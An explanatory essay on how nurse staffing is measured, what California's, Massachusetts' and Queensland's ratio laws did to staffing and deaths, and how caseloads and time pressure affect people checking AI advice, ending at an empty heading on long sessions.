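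*Relationships between Alternative Nurse Staffing Level Measurements and Nurses' Perceptions* (Hong, Chung and Jo, 2023) has a similar problem. It reports 3.2 patients per nurse on six wards of a South Korean hospital, which looks generous next to California only because the calculation divides patients by all the nurses who worked that day across three shifts. Each ward had about 33 patients and ten nurses a day, so only three or four nurses were on duty at once, and each had nearly ten patients.

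### Hospital averages or individual shifts

*How Many Nurses per Patient?* (Spetz, Donaldson and colleagues, 2008) compared two standard sources of data on the same 349 California hospitals, a national survey and the state's own records. The sources agreed closely on how many registered nurses the hospitals employed, with averages of 231 and 235 and a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). They agreed less on registered nurse hours per patient day, which averaged 9.53 in one source and 8.84 in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

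Separate counts of nurses and patients probably agree across datasets because large hospitals have many of both in any dataset. Dividing one count by the other removes the effect of size and leaves the errors. The national survey also counts nurses in outpatient clinics. Researchers often correct for this by adding an estimate of outpatient days based on revenue, but that lowered the average ratio from 9.53 to 5.81 and left the two sources agreeing slightly less.

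Surveying nurses avoids some of these problems. *Associations Between Nurse Staffing Levels and 30‐ and 60‐Day Readmissions* defends surveys on the ground that administrative databases usually include nurses who don't work at the bedside. But the study averaged the answers across all wards and shifts, and included hospitals where as few as five nurses responded.

Average staffing figures can hide large differences between shifts and between days of the week. The 82 Japanese wards that Morioka and colleagues studied provided an average of 4.4 nursing hours per patient day, or about 5.5 patients per nurse. They provided 2.6 of those hours during the eight-hour day shift, or about three patients per nurse, and 1.8 during the other 16 hours, or about nine patients per nurse. In *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, Williams, Zheng and White (2019) found that total staffing in American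 nursing homes was about 17 percent lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurse staffing was 38 percent lower.

Shift-level data are noisy because a single ward has few falls or bedsores in a month, and the number varies by chance. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*, an American study of trends and seasons, could detect seasonal links between staffing and these harms only after pooling many wards. Spetz and colleagues noted in 2008 that most ward-level studies had found weaker links than hospital-level studies, or none. Noise could explain the difference, but so could confounding between hospitals, which ward-level studies remove. The shift is still the better unit for setting a limit, because a good annual average can include nights when a nurse has nine patients.

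### Who counts as a nurse

The National Quality Forum's *Nursing Hours per Patient Day*, a standard American definition, counts the hours actually worked ("productive" hours) by nurses responsible for direct patient care. One version includes only registered nurses, and another adds practical nurses, who have less training, and assistants.

Hospitals can't always follow that definition. According to Spetz and colleagues, payroll systems record hours worked, but many don't separate patient care from supervision and coordination. This is why Ward B comes out ahead in the table. Its 5.5 payroll hours convert to 4.4 patients per nurse, although the nurses who are assigned patients have six each.

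Counting assistants changes the measured workload even more. At the hospital in southern England where Griffiths and colleagues studied deaths, patients got an average of 4.75 hours a day from registered nurses and 2.99 from assistants. That is about five patients per registered nurse, or three per staff member if assistants are counted. The second figure treats the two groups as interchangeable, which the evidence on deaths gives little reason to do.

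Breaks affect nursing workload more than they appear to. If each of Ward A's four night nurses takes an hour off in turn, three nurses have eight patients each for a third of the night. The ward's staffing is 5.0 hours per patient day if calculated from a payroll that includes break time, but 4.6 without the ten hours of breaks taken over the day and night.

Nurses can also hide a shortage by working through their breaks. For *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements*, Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020) asked the nurse in charge of each shift on 81 English hospital units whether staff had missed breaks because of short staffing. The nurses reported missed breaks on 5 percent of shifts overall and on 29 percent at the worst unit.

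### Patients who come and go

Spetz and colleagues point out that a nurse with five patients may look after ten in a shift, if all five go home and five others take their beds. The nurse has to complete paperwork for each patient who leaves and assess each new one, but a headcount at any moment would show only five patients.

It is hard to tell how much patient turnover adds to nurses' workload. Counting everyone who worked that day, the Korean wards had nearly the same number of patients per nurse on weekdays (3.25) as at weekends (3.06). Admissions, discharges and transfers averaged 14 per ward on weekdays and six at weekends. On a scale from −10 for far too many staff to +10 for far too few, nurses rated staffing at 3.4 on weekdays and 1.7 at weekends. They were also more tired on weekdays. However, turnover had no significant effect in Hong and colleagues' statistical models, and the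 gap between weekdays and weekends remained after they accounted for it. Something else about weekdays, such as planned operations, may matter more.

Every ten minutes, observers at the same hospital noted what each nurse was doing. Direct care took 31 percent of nurses' working time, and reading and writing records took 41 percent. Two patients who need the same treatment may therefore take quite different amounts of time if one of them has just arrived.

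Researchers can add patient turnover as a separate measure. Griffiths and colleagues marked a day as unusually busy if admissions per nurse were more than 25 percent above the ward's average, which happened on about a quarter of days. This ratio rises when there are more admissions or fewer nurses, but it leaves out the work of discharging patients.

### Whether acuity ratings are reliable

Acuity tools estimate how much care patients need. The Safer Nursing Care Tool, which about 80 percent of England's acute hospitals use, is one of the simpler kinds. *The association between 12-hour shifts and nurses-in-charge's perceptions of missed care* lists its five levels as 0, 1a, 1b, 2 and 3. The nurse in charge assigns each patient to a level, and each level has a multiplier for calculating the staff required. Other tools add up the time for individual tasks, sometimes more than 200, or score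 patients on several kinds of need.

Ward A's target could come from a tool like this. Suppose each light patient needs 3 hours of nursing a day, each medium patient 6 and each heavy patient 10. With twelve light, six medium and six heavy patients, the ward's target is 36 + 36 + 60 = 132 hours. If someone re-rates three of the heavy patients as medium, the target falls to 120 and the ward is no longer short.

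Tools for measuring nursing workload give different estimates of how many hours of care patients need. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison of five systems on the same 256 patients. The results were highly correlated, so the systems gave broadly similar rankings of which patients needed more care, but the average requirement ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours per patient per day. For a ward of 24 patients, that difference is about nine 12-hour shifts a day.

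Nursing workload is hard to measure partly because the same task can take very different amounts of time. In a Belgian study that the review cites, settling a bedridden patient took less than 5 minutes in a quarter of cases and more than 25 minutes in another quarter. A tool that assigns an average time will often be wrong about a particular patient, and nobody knows how far the errors cancel out across a ward.

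The independent test of the Safer Nursing Care Tool, which covered more than 22,000 days of ward data, had mixed results. For each registered nurse hour per patient that a unit fell short of the tool's requirement, the odds that the nurse in charge reported enough staff were 11 percent lower, and the odds that necessary care went undone were 14 percent higher. So the tool does track real differences in whether staffing is adequate, although the same nurse supplied both the patient ratings and the opinions about staffing.

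The tool was less good at setting the number of nurses to employ. Its handbook recommends at least 20 days of ratings, but with that much data the margin of error was within half a post either way on only 3 of 86 units. With 180 days, it was that narrow on 53 of 77. Surgical units also had 46 percent lower odds of reporting enough staff than medical or mixed units with the same measured shortfall, so the tool probably misses some surgical work.

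Studies of newer tools often report high agreement between raters. Dellesjö, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, had ten Swedish nurses and assistant nurses rate 25 written cases. Agreement was 0.955 for basic care and 0.905 for advanced care, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.9 counts as excellent. But these figures are for the average of all ten people's ratings, and the standard formula for converting them to a single rater gives about 0.68 and 0.49. On the wards at least two people rate each patient together, so agreement in practice may be somewhat better than the single-rater figures.

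Control over the tool is a separate problem. In Sweden, senior managers decided to introduce acuity ratings, nursing staff helped write the items and agreed their weights, and staff on each ward do the rating. That gives nurses more say than a tool bought from a vendor would. But nurses who want help have a reason to give patients higher ratings, while a tight budget gives managers a reason to choose a tool with low weights. The English test provides little evidence about these incentives, because the health service does not pay hospitals according to the ratings, and reliability could be quite different where ratings determine budgets.

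### Targets that may themselves be too low

A staffing shortfall is only as informative as the target used to calculate it. Zaranko and colleagues used the "fill-rate", the hours nurses worked as a share of the hours the ward had planned. Ward A's nurses worked 120 of 132 planned hours, a fill-rate of 91 percent. A manager could raise it to 100 percent by adding a nurse or by cutting the plan to 120 hours.

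Staffing targets can also be unintentionally too low. The review of staffing tools found plenty of evidence that people's views of how many nurses a ward needs stay close to the number it has had. In Finland, patients did better when staffing was above the level defined as optimal in a widely used acuity system. The English test found no level, including the tool's recommended one, at which extra staff stopped improving nurses' reports. If the target were high enough, the benefit of extra staff should shrink once a ward reached it.

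A more elaborate statistical model can still take a ward's usual understaffing as its baseline. Bachnick, Unbeck and colleagues (2024), in *TAILR (Nursing-Sensitive Events and Their Association With Individual Nurse Staffing Levels) Project*, planned to compare the number of nurses on each shift with the number a model would expect, given the patients, their diagnoses and the day's admissions. This would account for both acuity and turnover, but the researchers would fit a separate model to each ward's own staffing, so a ward that is always short of nurses would have a low expected number.

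Because demand varies, average demand can be the wrong staffing target even when it is measured correctly. The review describes two modelling studies in which the best staffing level was higher than average demand required. In one of them, the apparent overstaffing saved money, partly because spare nurses could cover understaffed wards.

### Simple ratios or acuity

The best argument for a ratio is that a nurse or an inspector can count a nurse's patients without using software or arguing about whether a patient scores a 2 or a 3. A ratio is hard to manipulate only if the rule applies at every moment, counts only nurses who have patients, and requires cover for breaks. Ward B could meet a limit of five if the hospital could divide its patients by everyone on the payroll.

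Supporters of acuity-based measurement argue that patients differ too much for a single nurse-to-patient ratio. At the English hospital, registered nurse hours per patient day ranged from 2.91 on a respiratory ward to 9.61 on a high-care kidney ward, so a ratio suited to the respiratory ward would leave the kidney ward dangerously short of nurses.

Hong and colleagues tested how well patients per nurse and patient acuity accounted for nurses' own reports of shortage, tiredness and quality of care over 168 ward-days. Statistical models using patients per nurse explained 14 to 18 percent of the variation in these reports. Models using acuity explained 19 to 31 percent, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

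The weights in that study also look doubtful. One of its acuity measures counted one patient in the highest group as equal to 7.4 in the lowest, but observers found that the highest group got only 1.8 times as much nursing time. The sickest patients may have been going without care they needed, or the scores may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

It is also less clear that acuity predicts harm to patients better than the number of patients per nurse does. In the Finnish research, which included deaths, the acuity measure was not clearly superior. Some researchers skip the calculation and ask nurses directly. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, for example, asks them whether their workload is safe. Their answers can reflect things no formula covers, but they don't give a manager a number of nurses to roster.

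California's law combines both approaches. It sets a minimum nurse-to-patient ratio and requires an assessment of whether patients need more nurses. This seems the most sensible arrangement on this evidence, because the ratio still protects patients if the assessment tool is manipulated or badly designed, and hospitals can use the tool to add staff where the ratio is too crude.

### Cases, minutes or weighted cases for AI reviewers

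An employer could measure a reviewer's workload in cases, in minutes or in cases weighted by difficulty. Cases are the easiest to check because each reviewed output leaves a record, but a simple count doesn't show when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. Suppose a reviewer has 60 cases a day, of which 40 take four minutes each and 20 take twelve, for a total of 400 minutes. If the software starts approving the easy cases by itself and the employer replaces them with hard ones, the 60 cases take 720 minutes, which is too much for an eight-hour day even though the employer has kept to the same cap.

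Like admissions, overrides add work that a count doesn't show. If agreeing with the software takes five minutes and overriding it takes fifteen, because the reviewer has to write reasons or call a doctor, then 60 cases take 300 minutes with no overrides and 400 minutes with ten. A daily quota would therefore reward reviewers for not overriding.

Measuring minutes per case deals with both problems, but an employer can inflate the figure the way Ward B inflates its nursing hours. Ten staff working eight hours on 480 cases appear to have ten minutes for each. If two of the ten only supervise, the real figure is eight minutes, and breaks and meetings reduce it further. Software can record how long each case is open, but nobody may be reading it for all of that time.

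Weighted case counts reflect the work involved most closely, but they are also the easiest to manipulate. If an easy case counts as one unit and a hard case as three, 40 easy and 20 hard cases total 100 units. If the employer cuts the weight of a hard case to two, the same work totals 80 units, which leaves room for ten more hard cases under a cap of 100. An employer might also base the weights on the software's confidence in each decision. A confident mistake would then count as an easy case, and the reviewer would have the least time for an error that only a person was likely to catch.

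A cap on the unweighted number of cases is the hardest of the three to fake, provided that a case means one output about one person. Weights could then lower the cap for difficult work but never raise it. Someone other than the employer would need to set the weights by timing a sample of reviews, including overrides, and repeat the timing whenever a software change altered which cases reached a person.

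## What changed after nurse ratios became law

California was the first American state to limit the number of patients per nurse on ordinary hospital wards. Under its law, Assembly Bill 394 (AB 394), many hospitals had to add nurses by a certain date, whether or not they were improving in other ways. Researchers don't have such a date when they only compare hospitals with one another.

### How California set its limits

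Two weaker rules preceded the ratio law. From the late 1970s, intensive care nurses could have no more than two patients each, and from 1996 every hospital had to send the state a plan that matched its staffing to how ill its patients were. Each hospital wrote its own plan, and *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?* (Raja, 2023) cites evidence that the plans did little to constrain hospitals. The state's main nursing union wanted fixed ratios. Voters rejected one version in 1996 and Governor Pete Wilson vetoed another, but Governor Gray Davis signed the ratio law, AB 394, in October 1999.

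The original bill listed the ratios, but legislators amended it so that the Department of Health Services would choose them. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) describes two years of hearings, for which the two largest nursing unions and the hospitals' association each proposed ratios. According to a 2009 brief by Spetz, Chapman and colleagues, a literature review for the department found a handful of studies that consistently linked staffing to quality of care, but none that identified an ideal ratio. Park Nicollet Methodist Hospital (2023) later sent that brief to Minnesota legislators as an argument against ratios there.

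The limits took effect on 1 January 2004, more than four years after the law passed. On medical and surgical wards, each nurse could have up to six patients at first, and the limit was due to fall to five in 2005. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration suspended that reduction in November 2004, but a court overturned the suspension, and the limit of five applied from April 2005. Licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, could make up to half of the nurses a hospital counted toward the limits. The state excused 38 small rural hospitals.

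The ratios apply at all times, including meal breaks, so a hospital needs someone to cover for each nurse who goes to lunch. Spetz, Chapman and colleagues interviewed managers at 12 hospitals, and most described this as a problem. Many had set up pools of nurses who moved between wards, and one hospital had created a short shift only to cover breaks. Managers overwhelmingly wanted the state to drop the words "at all times", but without them a hospital could comply with the law even if its nurses had more patients than the limit every lunchtime.

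For the first 16 years the state had no set fines for breaking the ratios. Inspectors could cite a hospital and require a plan to fix the problem, and could penalise it if the shortage put patients in immediate danger. Most hospitals seem to have complied anyway. Raja found that only 7 of 212 had too few nurses on average in 2006, though an annual average can hide many bad shifts. Since January 2020 the fine has been $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. Nurses' complaints are an important source of reports, so the number of known breaches depends partly on nurses' willingness to complain.

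### Nurses had about one patient fewer

Cook and colleagues compared staffing on medical and surgical wards at 294 California hospitals before (2000–02) and after (2005–06) the law took effect. The average fell from 5.08 patients per nurse to 4.08. They also tracked failure to rescue, counting deaths after any of six serious complications, such as pneumonia and sepsis.

| Patients per nurse in 2000–02 | Hospitals | Average before | Average after | Failure to rescue before | Failure to rescue after |
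|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The law caused only part of the fall. Hospitals that already had five or fewer patients per nurse cut the number by an average of 0.4, while hospitals above five cut it by 1.6. The difference, 1.2 patients per nurse, is a rough estimate of the law's effect on the hospitals it forced to act. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount.

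Other studies agree that staffing rose. Mark, Harless and colleagues (2013), in *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation*, found that, with few exceptions, California hospitals added significantly more nursing than hospitals in 12 states without ratios. Raja estimates that the hospitals below the required level gained 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day relative to the others, or 36 minutes without adjusting for how ill patients were. A comparison group matters because staffing was rising across the country. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* reports that registered nurse hours per patient day on general wards in American hospitals grew by 22.9 percent between 2004 and 2011.

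California needed more nurses to meet the ratios. In 2000 about one in five hospital posts for registered nurses was vacant. Between 2000 and 2007 the state gained 26 nursing programmes, an increase of about a quarter, and many nurses came from other states. Most of the growth was in newly licensed nurses, so the hospital nursing workforce became larger but less experienced.

Researchers disagree about whether hospitals met the ratios with lower-paid nurses. California Healthline's *California Hospitals Added RNs in Response to Nurse Staffing Law* reports a study which found that they mainly hired registered nurses. Raja finds that more than a third of the extra nursing time in affected hospitals came from vocational nurses. Cook's data suggest that both can be right. The state as a whole shifted towards registered nurses, but the hospitals with the heaviest workloads, which had to add the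 most staff, did not. Registered nurses' share of nursing hours in those hospitals was 86.2 percent before the law and 85.9 percent after, while in the hospitals with the lightest workloads it rose from 82.5 to 86.0 percent.

### Whether patients did better

The most favourable evidence comes from a survey of 22,336 hospital nurses in 2006, two years after the ratios began. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) compared California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no mandated ratios. Nurses in California averaged 4.1 patients each, while those in each of the other two states averaged 5.4.

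| Ward | Legal maximum in California, 2006 | California average | New Jersey average | Pennsylvania average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and surgical | 5 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Children's | 4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Cancer | 5 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Psychiatric | 6 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Intensive care | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Under the country's strictest staffing law, 33 percent of California nurses still said that their workload caused them to miss changes in patients' conditions, compared with 41 percent in New Jersey and 37 percent in Pennsylvania.

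Aiken and colleagues then linked the survey to the records of 1.1 million surgical patients. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 13 percent higher odds of death within California, 10 percent in New Jersey and 6 percent in Pennsylvania, the last close to the 7 percent Aiken had found there earlier. They estimated that surgical deaths would have been 13.9 percent lower in New Jersey and 10.6 percent lower in Pennsylvania if hospitals in those states had been staffed like California's. The Pennsylvania estimate looks high, because removing 1.3 patients per nurse at an odds ratio of 1.06 would cut deaths by only about 7 percent.

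The survey has no figures from before 2004, so it can't show whether California's patients did better than they would have without AB 394. The death rate was just under 1 percent in all three states, although differences between the states' patients could hide a benefit from the law. The study does show that the link between staffing and deaths also held in California, where the law had already removed most of the heaviest workloads.

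Cook and colleagues had figures from before the law and found no benefit. Failure to rescue fell by 2.8 percentage points in hospitals with more than five patients per nurse and by 3.7 points in the others. The hospitals that had to add nurses improved slightly less than those that didn't, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

For their main estimate, the researchers used each hospital's distance from the limit in 2000 to predict how far its workload would fall, then checked whether hospitals with larger predicted falls had larger improvements in failure to rescue. This excludes staffing changes that hospitals made for their own reasons, such as when a new management team changed staffing and also bought better equipment. The estimated effect of one more patient per nurse was −0.06 percentage points, or practically zero.

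Cook and colleagues gave up on a second measure, bedsores, because the records looked unreliable. At the best-staffed hospitals, the recorded rate rose from 2.4 to 3.1 percent while staffing hardly changed. They suspect the rate rose because nurses at these hospitals had started checking more carefully for bedsores and recording more of them.

Mark and colleagues grouped California hospitals into quarters by their staffing before the law and compared each group with similar hospitals in the 12 other states. Failure to rescue fell significantly more in some of the California groups, and infections caused by medical care rose significantly more in some. Changes in respiratory failure and sepsis after surgery did not differ significantly. With four outcomes in four groups, there were 16 comparisons. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result slightly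 more than half the time. The mixed results are therefore equally weak evidence of benefit and of harm.

*Using Minimum Nurse Staffing Regulations* (Spetz, Harless and colleagues, 2013) tested six measures of patient safety with the same kind of design, and Raja counts it among the studies that found no effect or mixed effects. Raja, however, found that heart attack patients in affected hospitals went home 5 percent sooner, or about a quarter of a day, and were no more likely to return within 30 days. The reduction grew from 2.6 percent in the first year to 6.9 percent in the third. Raja suggests that newly hired nurses improved with experience, which studies ending in 2006 would largely have missed. But a shorter stay is only indirect evidence of better care, and deaths in hospital did not fall.

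### Why the studies disagree

Aiken and colleagues compared hospitals with different staffing, while Cook and colleagues compared how hospitals changed. Adding nurses to meet a legal minimum doesn't give a hospital the other strengths that well-staffed hospitals often have. If those strengths explain most of Aiken's result, both studies could be correct. Cook and colleagues similarly suggest that extra nurses may save lives only in combination with other improvements.

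Hospitals may also have paid for the new nurses by cutting something else. A commentator in Medical Xpress' *More nurses for hospital patients* (2012) pointed out that nobody knows what other changes hospitals made to comply. Studies of the law measure the benefit of the added nurses combined with the harm from any such cuts. This is the right way to judge the law, but it can understate the benefit of the nurses themselves.

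The California studies also differ in statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Aiken's study covered more than a million patients, which gave it ample power but did not reduce confounding. Cook's design handles confounding better but had much less power. Its margin of error for the change in failure to rescue with one more patient per nurse ran from a fall of 1.1 percentage points to a rise of 1.0.

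A 7 percent increase in the odds would raise failure to rescue from 16.9 to 17.9 percent, at the edge of that range. If that were the true effect, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. Before the law, the same hospitals showed a difference of 0.3 percentage points per patient, and the study had roughly a one in ten chance of detecting an effect that small. Cook found no evidence of an effect, but that doesn't justify telling a legislature that ratios don't save lives.

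Deaths may also be a poor measure of the law's effect. Raja notes that most hospital deaths happen in intensive care, where AB 394 left the limit at two patients per nurse. The extra nurses went to ordinary wards, where they might have kept some patients from getting ill enough to need intensive care, but this would be hard to see in a few years of data.

### Massachusetts and Queensland

A 2014 Massachusetts law limits intensive care nurses to one or two patients, depending on how ill the patients are. Teaching hospitals had to comply by the end of March 2016. Law, Stevens and colleagues (2018) compared six of these hospitals with 114 in other states. Deaths, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by similar amounts in both groups. The odds ratio comparing the two changes was 1.01, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.06.

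Staffing hardly changed after the law. The Massachusetts units already averaged 1.38 patients per nurse, well within the limit of two. That average fell to 1.28, while the average in other states fell from 1.35 to 1.31 without a law. The drop in Massachusetts was therefore only about 0.06 patients per nurse larger than elsewhere. If each extra patient raises the odds of death by 7 percent, a difference that small would lower the odds by 0.4 percent. Even if each extra patient doubled the odds, the difference would lower them by only about 4 percent, which the study could easily have missed. The Massachusetts staffing figures are also limited because they come from only three hospitals.

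Anica Law, who led the study, told WBUR that it tested the law and could not show what higher or lower staffing would do (*Mass. Law On ICU Nurse Staffing Ratios Has Had Little Effect*, 2018). Opponents of ratios often overlook that distinction. The Park Nicollet letter, for example, cites the study to support its claim that ratios bring "no evidence of improved health outcomes".

Queensland, Australia, started from a worse position. In July 2016 it required 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse on day and afternoon shifts and seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared them with 28 hospitals that had no ratios. Of the 36 hospitals across both groups with reliable staffing figures, 30 had more than 4.5 patients per nurse before the law and 21 did two years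 later. Most of the change was at hospitals covered by the ratios.

| | California | Massachusetts | Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards | Medical and surgical | Intensive care | Medical and surgical |
| Patients per nurse allowed | 6, then 5 | 1 or 2 | Average of 4 by day, 7 at night |
| Staffing before | Average of 5.08; half of hospitals above 5 | Average of 1.38 | 30 of 36 hospitals above 4.5 |
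| Staffing after | Average of 4.08 | Average of 1.28 | 21 of 36 hospitals above 4.5 |
| Effect on deaths | Studies disagree | None detected | Deaths fell |

The odds of death fell by 11 percent in the Queensland hospitals with ratios and rose by 7 percent in the comparison hospitals, though that rise could be due to chance. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second (0.89 ÷ 1.07) gives 0.83, a relative fall of 17 percent. Readmissions rose in the comparison hospitals but not in those with ratios, and patients' stays shortened more in the hospitals with ratios.

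Better staffing probably doesn't explain all of that 17 percent. McHugh and colleagues found that one fewer patient per nurse cut the odds of death by 7 percent, so producing the whole difference would take about two and a half fewer patients per nurse. That seems like a lot, given that most hospitals still had more than 4.5 patients per nurse two years later. *RN4CAST Australia* (2021), a presentation of the results by Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, gives a more modest estimate of 145 deaths avoided, or about nine for every 10,000 patients in the hospitals with ratios.

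The staffing estimates come from surveys that 32 percent of nurses answered before the law and 27 percent answered after it. The government also chose which hospitals the ratios covered, so those hospitals may have differed from the others in ways that affected later death rates. Even so, the Queensland study is the best evidence that a ratio law can save lives, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and staffing rose mostly where the law required it.

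It also offers some direct evidence about missed problems. Before the law, nearly one nurse in three said there were too few staff to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse. Where workloads later fell by one patient per nurse, nurses had 13 percent lower odds of reporting too little time to notice such changes.

### When hospitals lose nurses for outside reasons

Raja cites a 2012 study by Gruber and Kleiner that found large increases in hospital deaths during nurses' strikes. Strikes are unrelated to how ill the patients are, so studying them avoids some of the problems of comparing hospitals. The study is good evidence that nurses prevent deaths, but it is of little use for setting a ratio, because losing much of the nursing staff overnight is very different from giving each nurse one more patient. Replacement nurses may also not know the hospital, and a strike disrupts other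 work.

In Denmark, a nurse shortage developed more slowly after a parental leave reform led many nurses to take time away from work and hospitals could not fully replace them. Friedrich and Hackmann (2021) found that readmissions rose, but deaths in hospital from heart attacks did not. Raja thinks the two studies' results differ because the shortages were different and some outcomes depend more on ward nurses than others.

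Hospitals can also become short of nurses when many patients arrive at once. Evans and Kim studied such surges in 2006 and, according to Cook and colleagues, found small increases in deaths that were often not statistically significant. Hospitals may have called in nurses for overtime during these surges, in which case each nurse's workload might hardly have changed.

### Costs and side effects

Raja estimates that AB 394 raised the wage bill per patient day by 9 percent on medical and surgical wards in the hospitals it affected. The average wage of registered nurses at those hospitals fell by 3.3 percent relative to other hospitals, probably because many of the new nurses were young. In Queensland, McHugh and colleagues estimate that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

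Affected hospitals in California also closed an average of 16 of their 118 medical and surgical beds. They had been using little more than half of the 118 before the law, so Raja interprets the closures mostly as a cut in spare capacity, though spare beds are useful on busy nights. Some managers interviewed by Spetz, Chapman and colleagues said that emergency patients waited longer and that, in rare cases, ambulances had to take patients elsewhere. *California's Minimum Nurse-Staffing Law and its Impact on Hospital Closure* (2016) suggests that mental health services may have shrunk as well.

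In Aiken's survey, 34 percent of California nurses said their hospital had reduced its use of unlicensed care staff since the law, and 10 percent said it had increased it. For support such as cleaning and clerical work, 27 percent reported a reduction and 7 percent an increase. Some managers told Spetz, Chapman and colleagues that registered nurses had taken on jobs such as bathing patients. A nurse with five patients and no assistant may have as much to do as one with six patients and some help, but the ratio reflects only the drop in patients. Raja found that hospitals replaced few of their other staff with nurses, so the loss of help probably offset only part of the gain from lower patient loads.

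Cook's figures give little sign that hospitals with fewer patients per nurse than the legal limit of five raised their caseloads toward it. Hospitals that started with four or fewer patients per nurse averaged 3.44 before the law and 3.45 after it, and those with between four and five moved further below the limit. But these are yearly averages for whole hospitals, so they would not show whether a manager used the limit to refuse extra help on a difficult shift. Managers in the 2009 interviews said that the ratios required too many nurses for some quiet periods, such as nights, and too few for patients with several complicated illnesses.

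### Staffing committees and public reporting

Most American states that regulate hospital staffing chose something weaker than a ratio. After California passed its ratio law, twelve states required hospitals either to have a committee that writes a staffing plan or to disclose their staffing levels. These rules let hospitals decide how many patients each nurse has. A committee can account for differences between wards, unlike a single ratio, and disclosure might embarrass a badly staffed hospital into hiring.

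There is much less evidence about whether either approach works. California's experience before 2004 is discouraging. Hospitals had been filing their own staffing plans since 1996, yet the average workload at the hospitals Cook studied rose from 4.95 patients per nurse in 2000 to 5.17 in 2001 and didn't clearly start to fall until the ratios were about to take effect. New Jersey passed a reporting law in 2005. In Aiken's survey the following year, only 19 percent of New Jersey's medical and surgical nurses had five or fewer patients, compared with 88 percent in California. One year is too short for a fair test, and the survey doesn't show what New Jersey's figure was before the law.

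Raja's 2023 paper listed California and Massachusetts as the only states with minimum nurse ratios in hospitals. Bills were pending at the time in Congress, New York and Pennsylvania, and Oregon has since introduced its own ratios. Enforcement also varies by country. England has national staffing guidelines, but hospitals that ignore them face no direct legal or financial consequences, according to *A Delphi-based framework for optimizing nurse staffing in Chinese hospitals* (2025).

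Hospitals also need enough nurses to meet a binding ratio. The Australian state of Victoria has ratios in law, but *Using Behaviour Diagnostics to Identify Enablers and Barriers*, a 2025 study of nursing managers at a large Melbourne health service, reports that staff shortages there caused daily breaches, with nurses looking after more patients than the law allowed.

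## Experiments on people checking machine advice under pressure

Researchers who study people checking AI advice can set the conditions and assign people to them at random, whereas hospital researchers have to work with the staffing they find and spend much of their effort ruling out other explanations for the deaths. Researchers running the AI experiments also know which of the machine's answers are wrong, so they can count both missed errors and wrong overrides, where a person rejects a correct answer.

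The ideal experiment for setting a daily caseload limit would run for weeks, giving some reviewers 50 cases a day and others 200, with the same share of wrong outputs. Experimenters have mostly run simpler studies, such as shortening the time for each case or changing how often errors appear, often in a single short session. Their results help explain why people miss errors but provide little evidence about how many cases are too many.

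### Automation bias when time is short

Accepting a machine's answer is quicker than checking it, so hurried reviewers might accept more wrong answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires.

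In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right when working alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. The average error in these cases was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it, but with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

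The results for all the images are firmer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Suppose the correct answer is below 25 percent, an expert's own estimate is 20, and the AI's is 40. The expert's final estimate would be 29.6 percent without the countdown and 30.8 with it. Both are wrong because they are above 25, which may be why hurrying moved the estimates without producing more wrong answers.

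The 7 percent figure is rough. Someone who estimates 24 percent one week may estimate 26 percent two weeks later without AI, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure that variation. But the 560 estimates also include many where the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to accept.

The experts also made poor use of good advice. They seemed reluctant to accept AI estimates, right or wrong, that contradicted their own, and good advice led them to correct a wrong estimate only 29 times. Even so, the AI helped on average. Hurried experts with the AI were off by 12.2 points, while unhurried experts without it were off by 13.6.

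*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on pathologists and time pressure, looked at which advice people follow. The pathologists relied more on AI estimates that were close to their own. Under time pressure they relied on the AI more overall, and it mattered less whether they had already agreed with it. Disagreement should make a reviewer look again, but it seems to have done so less when the pathologists were hurried.

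Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting results on time pressure. In one study, people relied on automation more when time was short, and in another they relied on it less. Researchers have linked automation bias mainly to doing several tasks at once, but they have also found it in people doing only one, perhaps because some machine answers are hard to verify.

### Attention over a long session

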